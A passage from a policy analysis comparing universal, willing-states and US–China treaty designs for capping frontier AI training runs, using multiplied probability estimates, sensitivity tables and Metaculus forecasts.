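Veto players can weaken or delay an agreement even when it is approved. In *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Elsig and Allee (2017) find that veto players often accept a new trade agreement but use their position to decide what goes into it. A legislature might likewise approve a training cap but insist on exemptions that make it useless. In *Delayed but not Derailed*, Stiansen expects judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to take longer to carry out when more veto players must approve the necessary laws. An AI treaty would therefore benefit more from a veto over repeal than from repeated votes on how to carry it out.

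### Three designs compared

The table compares three ways to build a treaty that limits frontier AI. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, and the last column is the product of these figures. "Restrains frontier AI" means the world's largest training runs are clearly smaller than they would have been without the treaty.

| Design | Adoption | Entry into force | Carried out | Restrains frontier AI | Success |
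|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty: adopted by consensus, with ten named ratifiers | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.5 | About 1% |
| Willing-states treaty: adopted by majority vote, without the leading AI powers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | About 2% |
| US–China treaty: opened to other states later | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.5 | About 6% |

All the inputs are assumptions. The chance that every named state ratifies is 0.11 for ten states and 0.64 for two, if each ratifies independently with probability 0.8. The 0.5 is generous given the meta-analysis, and only makes sense for a treaty with inspections and penalties. The willing-states treaty gets 0.05 because its members would have few frontier developers to restrain. The US–China treaty resembles the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose.

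The universal treaty has the lowest overall chance because ten particular states must all ratify it, but that result assumes their decisions are independent. The political climate could instead affect all ten, as in the earlier example, where each state's chance of ratifying was 0.98 in a good climate and 0.62 in a bad one. In that case, the chance that all ten ratify is 0.41, and the treaty's overall chance rises to almost 4%, ahead of the willing-states treaty. The US–China treaty's chance hardly changes, because its two ratifications were already fairly likely.

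The table also overstates the universal treaty's chances by giving both designs that include the United States and China a 0.3 chance of adoption, although the universal treaty needs every other state to agree as well. Negotiators could make consensus easier by weakening the text, but a weaker treaty would be less likely to restrain AI. If weakening it raised the chance of adoption to 0.6 but cut the chance of restraining AI to 0.1, the treaty's overall chance of success would be only 0.4%.

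The willing-states treaty has little room to improve at the early stages. Even if adoption, entry into force and implementation were all certain, its chance of success would be 5%, below the US–China treaty's. It would overtake the US–China treaty only if its chance of restraining frontier AI rose from 5% to more than about 13%. That could happen if its members included the EU and made foreign developers obey the cap as a condition of selling there. American and Chinese companies might then accept the cap to keep access to that market, or they might sell elsewhere.

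The US–China treaty's lead is more fragile than it looks, as the next table shows by changing one of the treaty's figures at a time.

| Step of the US–China treaty | Assumed chance | Value below which the willing-states treaty does better |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Entry into force | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Carried out | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Restrains frontier AI | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The main concern is the adoption figure, because the two governments have not begun to negotiate a cap. Smaller errors could also add up. Lowering all four figures by a fifth reduces the US–China treaty's chance from 5.8% to 2.4%, just above the willing-states treaty's 2.2%.

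Governments can pursue more than one of these designs. If willing states drafted a treaty while the United States and China negotiated their own, and the two efforts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 8%. The willing states' finished text might help the two powers by giving them definitions and inspection rules to copy. But it could hurt their negotiations if either saw it as an attempt to impose terms from outside.

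### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is a question on a public forecasting site about treaties that control or monitor AI development. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 19% chance that both countries would be party to one by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later, the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 had fallen to 16% and 25%.

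The US–China design has a 0.3 × 0.64, or about 19%, chance of being adopted and entering into force. This matches the forecast only by coincidence, so the match is not evidence that the estimate is right. The table sets no deadline, and the forecast also counts treaties that would only monitor AI, which are much easier to agree on than a cap.

On a narrower Metaculus question in June 2026, 49 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That is below the 11% chance of adoption at which the US–China treaty loses its lead. Using 9% for adoption cuts the treaty's overall chance to 1.7%.

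But the same deadline would lower the chance of the willing-states treaty, which nobody has started to negotiate. If its chance of adoption before 2029 were 0.4 instead of 0.8, its overall chance would be 1.1%, and the US–China treaty would again have the higher chance. The 9% may be out of date, since it predates the AI company leaders' September calls for a slowdown and the two later meetings between Trump and Xi.

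Events since then suggest that the estimate should not rise by much. Just before the September meeting, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The result was close to this forecast. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

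These forecasts cover only whether the two countries agree or join. Multiplying the 40% forecast for 2040 by the table's last two figures (0.6 and 0.5) gives a 12% chance of a treaty that restrains frontier AI. That is probably too high, because a treaty that only monitored AI would count towards the 40% and might not restrain anyone.
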